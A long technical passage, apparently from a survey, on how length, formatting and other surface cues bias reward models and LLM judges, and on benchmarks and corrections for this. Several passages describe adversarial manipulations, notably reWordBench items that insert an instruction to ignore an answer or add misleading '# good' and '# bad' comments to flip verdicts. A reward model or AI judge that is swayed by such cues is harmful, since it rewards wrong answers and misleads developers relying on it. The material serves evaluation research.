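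In an example that Liu and colleagues print, the Markdown and plain-text versions of the right answer about Schrödinger's cat differ in content as well as formatting. The Markdown version describes the experiment's apparatus, with its Geiger counter, hammer and poison, and gives the atom a 50% chance of decaying. The plain-text version leaves all this out. A reward model that scores the Markdown version higher may be responding to the better explanation rather than the formatting.

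Rewriting can also make an error easier or harder to find. One mathematics prompt asks where $\tan(\arccos(x^2))$ is defined. $\arccos(x^2)$ exists only for $x$ from −1 to 1, and it equals $\pi/2$, where the tangent is undefined, only at $x = 0$. The correct answer therefore excludes $x = 0$ from that interval, but the wrong answers exclude $x^2 = 1$ instead. A careful judge would find the detailed wrong answers easier to reject, because they also state that $\arccos(0) = \pi/2$, which contradicts their conclusion. The concise version omits this line.

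Another problem with Chat is that its wrong answers are longer, so length affects the Easy and Hard levels unequally. In the Easy comparison where the right answer is in Markdown and the wrong one is in plain text, they average 423 and 406 tokens, so length hardly helps the right answer. In the Hard comparison with the formats swapped, the right answer averages 351 tokens and the wrong one 489, or 39% more.

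This may help explain why the Hard chat score implies a larger style bonus for Skywork (1.26) than the Easy score (0.78). It can't be the whole explanation, because mathematics shows a smaller difference in the same direction even though its right and wrong answers are nearly the same length.

Summarising can also remove what made a right answer useful, which is one reason Land and Bikel flagged so many Hard chat pairs in their audit. A low Hard score in chat therefore reflects both style bias and a reasonable preference for more complete answers.

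Formatting can be controlled more tightly than length, because an answer can't become much shorter without losing either information or repetition. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers in Markdown and then delete the markup without changing the wording. A program checked that no markup remained, and the team read 50 pairs to check that the formatted and plain versions had the same content.

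### Adjusting for style with a regression

An evaluator can also leave the answers unchanged and estimate afterwards how much of the result is due to style. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a method of this kind for Chatbot Arena, and RM-Bench took its two style features, length and Markdown, from that method.

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to users' votes. Each model has one strength, $\beta$, instead of a separate score for each answer. Style control adds further terms to the usual formula:

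$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big)$$

Here $z_k$ is the difference between the two answers in style feature $k$, and $\gamma_k$ is the effect of that feature on the vote. The four features are length in tokens and the numbers of headings, lists and bold elements. Each difference is relative to the total:

$$z_k = \text{normalise}\left(\frac{f_{k,A} - f_{k,B}}{f_{k,A} + f_{k,B}}\right)$$

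Before the final rescaling, a 20-token gap counts as 0.33 when the answers are 20 and 40 tokens long, but only 0.02 when they are 500 and 520 tokens long.

The regression estimates all the strengths and style effects together, choosing the values that make the observed votes most probable. It can separate them because a model's answers are longer than its opponent's in some comparisons and shorter in others. If longer answers tend to win whichever model wrote them, the regression attributes that advantage to length rather than to the model's strength.

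LMSYS estimated a coefficient of 0.249 for length, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. For two equally strong models, one unit of length difference raises the longer answer's chance of winning from 50% to 56%. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Lists therefore seemed appealing mostly because long answers contain more of them.

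For example, suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against model B and its answers are always one unit longer. A 60% win rate corresponds to log-odds of 0.405. Length accounts for 0.249 of this, and the remaining 0.156 corresponds to a win rate of 54% after adjusting for length.

After the adjustment, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th in the ranking and GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes a later version that also adjusts for emojis and emotional tone.

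Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, applied the same idea to a judge. In AlpacaEval, a GPT-4 judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. The regression predicts the judge's preference from three terms:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_m \tanh\Big(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\delta_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

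Here $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the model's and the baseline's answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of their difference, and $\delta_x$ is the difficulty of instruction $x$. Because $\tanh$ levels off, extra length matters less as the difference grows. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predictions. The result estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

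Length control made the benchmark much harder to manipulate. When the baseline GPT-4 model was told to be concise or verbose, its ordinary win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its length-controlled win rate only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although with 38 models the improvement was only borderline significant (p = 0.07).

Dubois and colleagues also limited the size of the length coefficient in their regression. Without this limit, a developer could cut short the answers on which a model did badly, so that the regression would attribute the losses to length and remove them.

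The main weakness of both regressions is that length can correlate with quality. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question where a step-by-step explanation makes an answer both longer and better. A regression that includes length but not the quality of the reasoning will attribute some of that quality to length and remove it.

In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) tested how changes to answers affected a GPT-4 judge's preferences. When they repeated an answer three times, which made it longer without adding information, it won fewer than half of its comparisons with the original model's answers. Padding answers with broad, unrelated details also lowered the win rate sharply, while asking for thorough answers raised it. The judge evidently rewarded the information that longer answers tend to contain rather than their length.

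Hu and colleagues keep baseline answers of several lengths and compare each new answer with one of similar length, instead of using a regression. In one example, which asks whether a tweet is offensive, GPT-4 chose a long new answer over a shorter baseline answer that people preferred. When the baseline answer was about as long as the new answer, GPT-4 and people agreed. This method doesn't need to estimate how a judge would have treated an answer of a different length, but it requires more baseline answers.

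A regression can also show that users' choices are related to something outside the answer. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), which covers a similar ranking based on users' choices, found that answers that took longer to load were more likely to win. Users may have taken the delay as a sign of careful thinking, or slow models may have given better answers in ways the regression didn't measure. In the second case, controlling for loading time would unfairly penalise those models.

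For testing correctness, RM-Bench's approach has the advantage that the labels don't come from votes and that the designers set the styles themselves. A regression has the advantage of using natural answers that nobody has rewritten. Designers could combine the two by taking unaltered right and wrong answers and fitting

$$P(\text{reward model prefers the right answer}) = \sigma(\alpha + \gamma z)$$

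where $z$ is the right answer's advantage in length. The value $\sigma(\alpha)$ estimates accuracy at equal length, and $\gamma$ measures the bias. This would still go wrong if the pairs with longer right answers also had more obvious errors, but it would reveal problems with the rewriting if its results differed much from RM-Bench's.

### Removing the bias from reward models

Style bias begins in the training data. *Patterning in Practice* cites earlier findings that the longer answer is preferred in 56% to 63% of pairs across several open preference datasets, and that reward models turn this mild imbalance into a strong link between length and reward. Researchers have tried to remove the bias by changing the data and by correcting reward models after training.

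A correction that removes only the style bonus should raise Hard accuracy, lower Easy accuracy, and leave Normal accuracy unchanged. The table shows scores before and after each correction in three studies from 2026. The starting scores differ somewhat from the launch results, so only comparisons within a row are safe.

| Correction | Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
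| Length penalty | FsfairX | 88.4 → 82.4 | 75.7 → 77.1 | 49.8 → 59.6 | 71.3 → 73.0 |
| Local regression on length | FsfairX | 88.4 → 59.6 | 75.7 → 74.1 | 49.8 → 80.1 | 71.3 → 71.3 |
| Fixing selected neurons | FsfairX | 88.4 → 89.0 | 75.7 → 75.7 | 49.8 → 49.0 | 71.3 → 71.2 |
| SteerRM | Skywork 8B | 88.9 → 83.9 | 74.9 → 74.1 | 47.3 → 56.5 | 70.3 → 71.5 |
| Subtracting the average difference | Skywork 8B | 88.9 → 20.8 | 74.9 → 54.0 | 47.3 → 81.5 | 70.3 → 52.1 |
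| Reweighting the training pairs | Gemma 2 9B | 87.6 → 73.6 | 70.6 → 69.1 | 42.4 → 56.6 | 66.9 → 66.4 |

The FsfairX results come from *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026), which compares its own method with two older ones, a length penalty and local regression. The length penalty subtracts 0.001 points from an answer's reward for every character. Local regression estimates the typical reward for answers of each length and subtracts that estimate from the answer's reward.

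Both older methods raised Hard accuracy and lowered Easy accuracy, which Shinoda and colleagues describe as a trade-off. But a successful correction should lower Easy accuracy somewhat, because the model can no longer use style to pick the right answer. Normal accuracy is a better sign of damage, and the length penalty slightly improved it. Local regression overcorrected FsfairX, which then favoured plain answers. On another model, GRM, local regression brought the three scores almost level, at 69.5%, 70.2% and 67.0%, with a loss of 1.3 points on Normal.

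Shinoda and colleagues' own method finds neurons whose activity tracks length, paragraph breaks, bold text and two other features, and holds those neurons at their median values. It avoided the loss on Easy but barely changed Hard accuracy, which rose by 1.9 points for GRM and fell by 0.8 for FsfairX. These results suggest that the method avoided the trade-off mainly because it left most of the bias in place.

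SteerRM also changes the model's internal activity without retraining it. It uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks that activity down into many separate features. Sun and colleagues looked for features that consistently responded more strongly to the Markdown version of an answer than to the same text without markup. They set the top ten to zero whenever the reward model scored an answer. Most of the candidate features were in the model's early layers, and many responded to specific symbols, such as the asterisks around bold text.

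Across six reward models, the method raised Hard accuracy by an average of 7.3 points and lowered Easy accuracy by 5.1 and Normal accuracy by 1.0. All six models still did better on Easy than on Hard, by 17 to 42 points, so formatting features account for only part of the bias. Length, which the method did not target, may explain much of the rest.

A cruder version shows why Hard accuracy alone is not enough to judge a correction. Sun and colleagues averaged the difference in activity between the Markdown and plain versions, then subtracted that average from the model's activity. The Skywork model's Hard accuracy rose by 34 points, far more than with SteerRM, but its Normal accuracy fell to 54.0%, close to guessing, and its Easy accuracy fell to 20.8%. The model had largely lost the ability to recognise errors and favoured plain text instead.

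In *Patterning in Practice*, researchers estimated how giving each training pair more weight would affect the model's errors on the Easy, Normal and Hard comparisons. They then reweighted the pairs to improve Hard accuracy at the expense of Easy accuracy, and retrained the model. Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points, and Easy accuracy fell by 14.0.

This method uses RM-Bench to choose the weights, so RM-Bench is not an independent test of the result. On RewardBench 2, the retrained model lost 1.4 points. A more detailed version with separate targets for each domain raised the RM-Bench average by 1.7 points but lost 4.3 points on RewardBench 2. The simpler version also became much worse at harmless requests that sound alarming, which the researchers traced to a small class of training pairs.

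### Whether good formatting should count

Users do care about style, though all these methods treat its influence as a fault. In Scale AI's data, an answer 2,000 tokens longer than the other answer won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won only 20%. Models that often returned text without Markdown also tended to rank lower. A developer could not use a reward model that ignored layout to encourage answers that are easy to read.

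However, RM-Bench doesn't require a reward model to ignore layout, because none of its nine comparisons is between two right answers. A reward model could prefer the Markdown version of every right answer and still score 100% on all three levels, as long as this preference never outweighed an error. The answers about Schrödinger's cat exposed a problem because a decorative clause counted for far more than correct physics.

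Users' preferences are also a poor guide to how heavily to penalize an error. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models compare deliberately flawed answers, and found that answers with factual errors were rated above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. *Style Outweighs Substance* similarly reports that LLM judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

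Penalizing length in a reward model's scores affects the models that developers train with it. When Shinoda and colleagues used FsfairX to select training data for a Llama 3 model, adding the length penalty raised that model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 37.8% to 44.0%, but lowered its ordinary win rate from 49.7% to 46.9%. Whether the penalty helped depends on whether the extra length was useful to readers, which neither win rate measures.

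The objection is strongest in chat, where a full answer with one small mistake can be more useful than a correct 40-token summary. In mathematics and code, good formatting can't make up for a wrong result or a broken program, so a low Hard score in those domains is much clearer evidence of a fault in the reward model. The fairest Hard comparison for chat is between a correct answer in plain text and a wrong one in Markdown, since both are detailed. Hard accuracy averages this comparison with two others in which the correct answer is only a short summary, so benchmark results would be more informative if they included all nine accuracies.

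## Checking for other surface cues

Designers usually control length and Markdown, but any feature that is more common in right answers than in wrong ones can reveal which answer is right. No designer can list every such feature in advance, so it helps to audit the finished benchmark, which can find some of those the designer missed. The easiest audits don't need a reward model.

### Rules that ignore correctness

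A program that always picks the longer answer can't detect errors, so it should score at chance. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (Nandakishore, 2026) ran this program on four benchmarks, leaving out RewardBench 2's Ties domain.

| Benchmark | Chance (%) | Picking the longest answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 50 | 44.1 |
| RM-Bench | 50 | 46.8 |
| JudgeBench | 50 | 46.7 |
| RewardBench 2, best-of-4 items | 25 | 22.3 |
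| RewardBench 2, split into pairs | 50 | 41.8 |

Always picking the longer answer does not beat chance on any of these benchmarks. But a rule that scores below chance also reveals a cue, because reversing it gives a score above chance. On RewardBench, always picking the shorter answer would score about 55.9%. Suppose that two reward models each detect the mistake in 30% of pairs, and that in the rest one picks the shorter answer and the other picks the longer. By the formula $A = d + (1-d)\,s$, they score 69.1% and 60.9%, and the eight-point difference comes entirely from how they use length.

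For RewardBench 2, the best-of-4 figure makes length look like a weaker cue than it is. The right answer is the longest of the four in 22.3% of items, close to the 25% expected by chance, but it is shorter than the wrong answer in 58.2% of pairs. These two figures imply that the right answer is the shortest of the four in 19% to 48% of items. A designer should therefore score a rule that picks the shortest answer as well as one that picks the longest.

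JudgeBench's result may be due to chance. Nandakishore ran the scoring on 70% of the pairs in each benchmark. For JudgeBench, that is at most 434 pairs, which gives a standard error of at least 2.4 points. RM-Bench's matrix of styles balances length by design, and the small remaining deficit is consistent with its wrong answers being longer in chat and safety. Overall scores can also hide a cue that points in opposite directions in different subsets, as refusal does in RewardBench's Safety section, so a designer should run each rule on each subset separately.

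Another useful baseline is a rule that gives the same answer every time. Nandakishore mainly studied CLM, an open model that chooses between answers by comparing numerical representations of text. On HaluEval, a test of whether answers contain invented information, CLM gave every item the same label and scored 58.1%, because that label is correct for 58.1% of the items. Compared only with 50%, the score would look like a weak but real ability.

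These rules measure surface cues in the benchmark. To measure each reward model's preference for longer answers, Nandakishore counted how often it picked the longer one, first over all pairs and then over only the pairs in which the shorter answer was correct.

| Model | Picked the longer answer, all pairs (%) | Picked the longer answer when the shorter was correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-8B, a reward model | 48.1 | 8.2 |
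| Qwen3-8B, a judge | 55.9 | 34.2 |
| CLM | 47.6 | 45.3 |

The second column is an error rate, so a perfect model would score 0. CLM's two figures are nearly equal because length barely affects its ratings, but correctness barely affects them either. A small difference between the columns therefore doesn't show that a model is good.

The first column is also easy to misread. It should be compared with how often the longer answer is correct, which is roughly 45% of the time based on the length rule's scores. Assuming that share, the Qwen judge was right on about 82% of the pairs in which the longer answer was correct and about 66% of the others. The Skywork model's figures are about 97% and 92%, a gap small enough to depend on the exact share assumed.

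### Changing the text but not the ranking

A rule can only test for a cue that the auditor has thought of. A more general check is to alter both answers, or the prompt, in a way that shouldn't change which answer is better, and see whether the reward model changes its mind. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, applied 28 such transformations to RewardBench. If $\tilde{x}$, $\tilde{y}_c$ and $\tilde{y}_r$ are the altered prompt and answers, a robust reward model should satisfy

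$$\mathbb{1}\big[r(x,y_c) > r(x,y_r)\big] = \mathbb{1}\big[r(\tilde{x},\tilde{y}_c) > r(\tilde{x},\tilde{y}_r)\big]$$

The scores themselves may move. Putting an answer in quotation marks might reasonably lower its score, but it should affect both answers alike.

Some transformations follow a fixed template, such as adding ten quotation marks on each side of the text. Others imitate ordinary noise, including typing errors, paraphrases by a language model, and letters replaced by near-identical ones from another alphabet. Each of the rest applies to one domain and changes code, mathematics or safety prompts. The table shows the accuracy of two reward models and one judge before and after some of these transformations.

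| Transformation | Skywork-Reward 8B v0.2 | URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | Skywork-Critic 70B (judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add quotation marks | 91 → 92 | 87 → 86 | 95 → 95 |
| Typing errors from neighbouring keys | 91 → 87 | 85 → 84 | 92 → 90 |
| Paraphrase | 91 → 75 | 85 → 73 | 92 → 82 |
| Look-alike letters | 90 → 59 | 84 → 60 | 92 → 59 |
| Put the right answer before the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it | 91 → 82 | 87 → 44 | 95 → 81 |
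| Swap the answer formats in mathematics | 95 → 73 | 98 → 91 | 97 → 83 |
| Add "# bad" to every line of both programs | 93 → 93 | 86 → 89 | 99 → 99 |
| Add "# bad" to the right program, "# good" to the wrong one | 93 → 22 | 86 → 15 | 99 → 42 |
| Append the other program after the final return | 93 → 15 | 86 → 13 | 99 → 49 |

The mathematics result exposes a flaw in RewardBench. Wu and colleagues noticed that in every mathematics pair, the right solution puts its result in a LaTeX box, while the wrong one puts it under the heading "# Answer". A program that searched for the box would score 100%. When the team swapped the two formats, accuracy fell for nine of the ten models they tested, and the average drop across all ten was 10.5 points. A model that relied only on the format would have dropped to zero, so the models were also using the content, but part of their original score came from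 the format.

The code comments, which don't change what the code does, show how to isolate a cue. Adding "# bad" to both programs left these three models' accuracy unchanged or slightly higher. Adding "# bad" only to the right program and "# good" to the wrong one reversed most verdicts. Appending the other program also leaves the output unchanged, because a program stops at its return statement, but both reward models then chose the wrong program more than four times out of five.

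A drop in accuracy doesn't always mean that a reward model relies on a surface cue. One transformation encodes the prompt in a simple letter-shifting cipher, and a reward model that fails on it may just be bad at deciphering. A paraphrase can also obscure or fix the error that made an answer wrong. Wu and colleagues checked some paraphrases by hand but can't guarantee that the paraphrases preserve meaning. A drop after the format swap is much stronger evidence of a surface cue, because the swap changes a feature that correlated perfectly with the labels and leaves the mathematics unchanged.

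The transformations also changed how the models ranked. Of the seven reward models, the one with the highest original accuracy lost first place after 18 of the 28 transformations.

Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase. It was less accurate than a model trained in the standard way on the original Chat-Hard pairs (66.4% versus 70.6%) but more accurate on the transformed pairs (57.7% versus 54.1%), so the original pairs alone would have ranked the less robust model higher.

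### Adding a named cue to the wrong answer

reWordBench mostly alters both answers in the same way. To measure a particular bias, a designer can instead give the cue to the wrong answer and take it away from the right one. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, built JudgeBiasBench this way. They started from pairs that people had labelled and had Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite both answers, changing as little else as possible. Gemini 2.5 Pro then compared the rewritten answers, and the team kept only the pairs on which its verdict matched the original human label. For every cue except length, they also excluded pairs whose wrong answer was more than twice as long as the right one.

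Their main measure, the bias sensitivity rate, is the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong after the rewriting:

$$\text{BSR} = \frac{\text{pairs judged correctly before and wrongly after}}{\text{pairs judged correctly before}}$$

This rate leaves out the pairs that a model misjudged from the start, which is meant to separate bias from inability. The table gives the rate, in percent, for the seven subsets about an answer's surface quality. The last column is for a reward model that Malik and colleagues trained.

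| Subset (pairs) | What the wrong answer gains | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length (291) | Extra words | 11.2 | 15.5 | 38.2 |
| Authority (380) | Citations or references | 3.1 | 3.6 | 6.3 |
| Beauty (304) | Attractive formatting | 22.1 | 20.4 | 35.2 |
| Assertiveness (351) | Strong confidence | 5.9 | 6.3 | 20.7 |
| Sycophancy (295) | Agreement or flattery | 8.1 | 13.7 | 19.8 |
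| Sentiment (397) | Emotional tone | 5.5 | 4.7 | 8.6 |
| Concreteness (362) | Figures and technical terms | 1.7 | 7.9 | 18.9 |

Both reward models judged about 83% of the unaltered pairs correctly, but the second was roughly twice as sensitive to the added cues. An ordinary accuracy score would have shown no difference between them. Length and formatting were the strongest cues for both, which supports designers' focus on them.

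However, the bias sensitivity rate overstates bias in strong models, because any rewriting will flip some close verdicts. On these seven subsets and two others about gender and race, 288 of the Skywork model's verdicts went from right to wrong, but 243 went from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell only from 83.0% to 81.5%. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, tested on all twelve of the benchmark's subsets, 1,087 verdicts went from right to wrong and 118 went from wrong to right, which is clear evidence of bias. A set of control pairs, rewritten without adding the cue, would show how many flips come from the rewriting alone.

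Another approach is to compare models' preferences with people's. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) uses answers altered to exaggerate one feature, such as a concise answer with redundant phrases added. Reward models and judges preferred the more structured version 89.5% of the time and the more verbose one 60.1% of the time. For vague language and jargon, their preferences differed from people's in more than half of cases.

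Rewritten answers may contain traces of the rewriting, so some designers look for natural answers in which style and quality conflict. In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) selected pairs from Chatbot Arena in which the voter preferred the shorter answer, and the longer one was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much Markdown. The resulting set, Arena-StyleConflict, has 1,000 English pairs, none about code. The table shows the accuracy of five reward models on this set and two others, in percent.

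| Reward model | RM-Bench, Hard | Arena-StyleConflict | JudgeBiasBench, seven subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 60.0 | 22.9 | 73.9 |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 48.9 | 36.2 | 70.1 |
| GRM-Llama3.1-8B | 50.9 | 34.1 | 70.1 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 44.6 | 20.3 | 63.2 |
| InternLM2-7B | 58.3 | 50.7 | 57.8 |

InternLM2 did best on Arena-StyleConflict and worst on JudgeBiasBench, while the small Skywork model did best on JudgeBiasBench and second worst on Arena-StyleConflict. Resistance to style is evidently not a single skill, so none of these test sets can replace the others.

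Low scores on Arena-StyleConflict also need careful interpretation, because selecting votes that go against the usual preference for long answers raises the share of careless votes. If voters truly prefer the longer answer in 65% of pairs and 10% of votes are careless errors, then 38 of every 100 votes go to the shorter answer. Of those 38, 6.5 are errors, so the error rate in the selected set is 17%.

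The set also tests only for a bias towards longer answers, so a reward model that always picked the shorter answer would score 100%. Liu, Miao and colleagues edited the final layer of each reward model to weaken its dependence on features such as length, and raised average accuracy on the set from 32.8% to 50.8%. Without a matching set in which voters preferred the longer answer, it is unclear whether the edit removed the bias or merely pushed the models towards short answers.

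### Searching for biases nobody has listed

All these tests begin with a list of suspects. BiasScope, the method that Lai and colleagues developed, uses a language model to extend the list. It starts with seven known biases and repeats a cycle of up to four rounds:

1. A "teacher" model, Qwen2.5-72B, rewrites the wrong answers in RewardBench so that each displays a bias from the list.
2. The judge under test compares the answers and explains its verdicts.
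3. Where the judge was wrong, it explains its reasoning further.
4. The teacher reads these explanations, names any biases it finds, and merges duplicates.
5. The teacher applies each new bias to the wrong answers in JudgeBench. A bias joins the list if the judge's error rate rises.

The search found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven small judges, including preferences for novel information and for answers that repeat the source text exactly. On average, the rewritten answers raised error rates on JudgeBench by 6.9 points. The largest rise, 11.1 points, was in mathematics, where the judges had originally made the fewest errors.

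These counts are probably too high. The fifth step accepts a bias if errors increase at all, so a bias with no real effect would pass about half the time. A judge's explanation also may not reliably show what caused its verdict.

Lai and colleagues also checked whether the rewriting had corrected some wrong answers and whether added length explained the judges' errors. A second model found that the supposedly wrong answer matched the right one in 8.5% of rewritten pairs, compared with 6.6% of the original pairs, so the rewriting rarely corrected an answer. On RewardBench, the rewriting raised two judges' error rates by an average of 20.8 points, but only 2.2 points of this rise remained when the team cut the rewritten answers back to about their original length. Lai and colleagues conclude that length isn't the main cause, but the results fit the opposite conclusion at least as well. Because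 truncation can also remove the added cue, this test can't settle the question.

The team used ten of the discovered biases to build a harder benchmark, JudgeBench-Pro. They made ten versions of each of JudgeBench's 620 pairs, kept the 1,341 that Qwen3-32B misjudged in both orders, and removed 163 after people found that the two answers reached the same result. GPT-4o was wrong on 74.7% of the remaining 1,178 pairs, while Doubao-Seed-1.6 was wrong on only 20.4%. The ten biases came from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, so a search with a small model can find weaknesses that much larger judges share.

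### Who wrote the answers

Authorship is a harder cue to remove, because every answer has an author. Malik and colleagues found that reward models tend to prefer text from their own base model's family, but one model's answers may also be better than another's. To account for differences in quality, the team compared how different reward models ranked the same answers, converting scores into ranks because reward models use different scales. A difference in quality affects every reward model's ranking, so it can't explain why Llama-based reward models rank Llama's answers higher than other reward models do.

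Reward models trained on the Tülu preference data, which includes answers from Tülu models, favoured Tülu's answers more than models trained on the Skywork data did. When Malik and colleagues looked at each training set separately, they found that reward models still favoured answers from their base model's family.

Research on judges gives a rough idea of how strongly models favour text from their own family. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) cites a study of four open-weight families in which judges favoured their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points, with no judge scoring its own answers. It also cites evidence that rewriting both answers in one style removes a third to a half of judges' preference for their own text, so style accounts for much of that preference. In *Play Favorites* (2025), Claude and GPT judges gave higher scores to other models from their own family, but Llama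 and Mistral judges didn't.

Malik and colleagues responded by drawing answers from many models: nine for Factuality, eight each for Math and Focus, and twelve for Safety. This keeps one family from dominating the benchmark, but it conflicts with the case for taking the right and wrong answers from the same model. If a reward model's score is quality plus a lean $b$ towards the author, the difference between two answers is

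$$r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) = q(x,y_c) - q(x,y_r) + b_{\text{author}(y_c)} - b_{\text{author}(y_r)}$$

If one model writes both answers, the last two terms cancel. If two different models write them, the terms remain, and drawing on a larger pool of models helps only if the terms average out over the benchmark. For that to happen, each model must supply right and wrong answers in equal proportion, but strong models naturally supply more right ones.

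A lean towards one model's answers can shift a reward model's score by a few points. In the earlier example of a pool with one strong and one weaker model, the strong model wrote only the right answer in 44% of pairs and only the wrong one in 11%, and one model wrote both answers in the rest. Suppose that two reward models judge quality equally well and would each score 75% with no lean, but one leans towards the strong model and the other towards the weaker one, each by 0.3 standard deviations of the quality difference. If quality differences follow a normal distribution, the two reward models score about 78% and 71%. Even in a balanced pool, each would lose about half a point, because the lean still decides some close pairs.

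A pool of models can also be less varied than its size suggests. Four of the nine models used for the Factuality items are Llama 3.1 models or Tülu models built on Llama 3.1.

The best compromise is to have one model write all the answers within each item but use many models across the benchmark, as Malik and colleagues did for Precise Instruction Following, though such items are hard to collect from strong models. If a designer has to mix models within items, they can select answers so that each model's share of the right answers matches its share of the whole pool. They can then test the result with a simple rule, as they did for length, by always picking the answer from the model with the highest overall accuracy and checking whether the score differs from chance.

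## Scoring with answer order, ties and several candidates

The scoring rule can change a model's result even when the prompts and answers stay the same. In October 2026, Nandakishore scored the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-8B on RewardBench 2 in two ways, leaving out the Ties domain. The model got 95.0% when the right answer had to beat one wrong answer at a time, but 87.6% when it had to beat all three wrong answers.

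### One right answer against three wrong ones

The second rule is the official one. In a best-of-4 item, the reward model scores all four answers separately and passes only if

$$r(x,y_c) > \max\big(r(x,y_1),\, r(x,y_2),\, r(x,y_3)\big)$$

where $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_1$ to $y_3$ are the rejected ones. Beating two of the three earns nothing.

A reward model that scores at random passes 25% of the time, because each of the four answers is equally likely to come out on top. It is tempting to multiply three even chances and get $0.5^3$, or 12.5%, but the three comparisons all use the same score for the chosen answer. If that answer has already beaten one rival, its score is probably high, so it has a better than even chance against the next. The correct product is

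$$\frac{1}{2}\times\frac{2}{3}\times\frac{3}{4} = \frac{1}{4}$$

After the first win, the chosen answer is the best of two. A third answer has a one in three chance of being the best of three, so the chosen answer stays ahead two times in three. By the same reasoning, it stays ahead of a fourth answer three times in four. Malik and colleagues chose this format partly because a lower chance level leaves more room between guessing and a perfect score, which helps on hard domains where many models do poorly.

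Good reward models show the same dependence. Skywork wins 95% of its comparisons, so if the three comparisons in each item were independent, it would pass $0.95^3$, or 85.7%, of the items. It actually passed 87.6%, so its errors cluster, and a right answer that loses to one wrong answer is more likely to lose to another. The clustering is mild, since an average of 0.15 losses per item and a 12.4% failure rate mean that only about 1.2 wrong answers outscore the right one in each failed item. The best-of-4 score would be 85% if every loss fell in a different item, and 95% if every right answer that lost once lost all three times.

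One possible reason for clustering is that some prompts are unusually hard, but the shared score could be enough to explain it. Suppose that the scores of right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, and that right answers score $\mu$ higher on average. Then

$$\text{Pairs} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt2}\right), \qquad \text{Best-of-4} = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \varphi(z)\,\Phi(z+\mu)^3\,dz$$

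where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. For each possible score of the right answer, the second formula takes the chance that all three wrong answers fall below it, then averages over those scores. The last column below uses each model's pair accuracy to find $\mu$ and predict its best-of-4 score. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Pairs | Best-of-4 | Pair accuracy cubed | Shared-score estimate |
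|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-8B, a reward model | 95.0 | 87.6 | 85.7 | 88 |
| CLM, which compares text representations | 59.3 | 35.1 | 20.9 | 34 |
| Qwen3-32B, a judge | 82.7 | 73.2 | 56.6 | 65 |
| Qwen3-8B, a judge | 75.8 | 67.5 | 43.6 | 55 |

For Skywork and CLM, which process each answer separately, the estimate is within about a point of the actual result. Cubing the pair accuracy works tolerably for a strong model but badly for a weak one. It predicts that CLM would do worse than guessing, but CLM did ten points better.

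Both judges did much better than either calculation predicts, but this doesn't mean that their errors cluster more. A judge in this test reads all four answers at once and makes a single choice, so it doesn't make three comparisons whose probabilities could be multiplied. Its verdicts on pairs come from separate prompts and may not form a consistent ranking, since a judge can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

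Seeing all the answers also gives a judge clues that a reward model lacks. For example, in RewardBench 2's Safety items, a judge could pick the only refusal because it differs from the other answers, without considering which behaviour is right. We can't tell from Nandakishore's scores whether the Qwen judges did this. A designer could find out by giving a judge the four answers without the prompt and checking whether it still scores above 25%.

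### Other tests with several candidates

Three earlier benchmarks also compare more than two answers per prompt. RewardMATH, by Kim, Kang and colleagues, compares one correct mathematics solution with nine incorrect ones. RMB uses people's prompts from many everyday uses and compares a preferred answer with a list of less preferred ones. In PPE's correctness data, each prompt has 32 answers, and the number of correct ones varies.

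| Benchmark | Candidates for each prompt | The reward model succeeds if | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2, except Ties | 1 right, 3 wrong | The right answer scores highest | 25% |
| RewardMATH | 1 right, 9 wrong | The right answer scores highest | 10% |
| RMB, multi-candidate part | 1 preferred, several others | The preferred answer scores highest | 1 divided by the number of candidates |
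| PPE Correctness, best of 32 | 32, right and wrong in varying numbers | Any right answer scores highest | The share of answers that are right |

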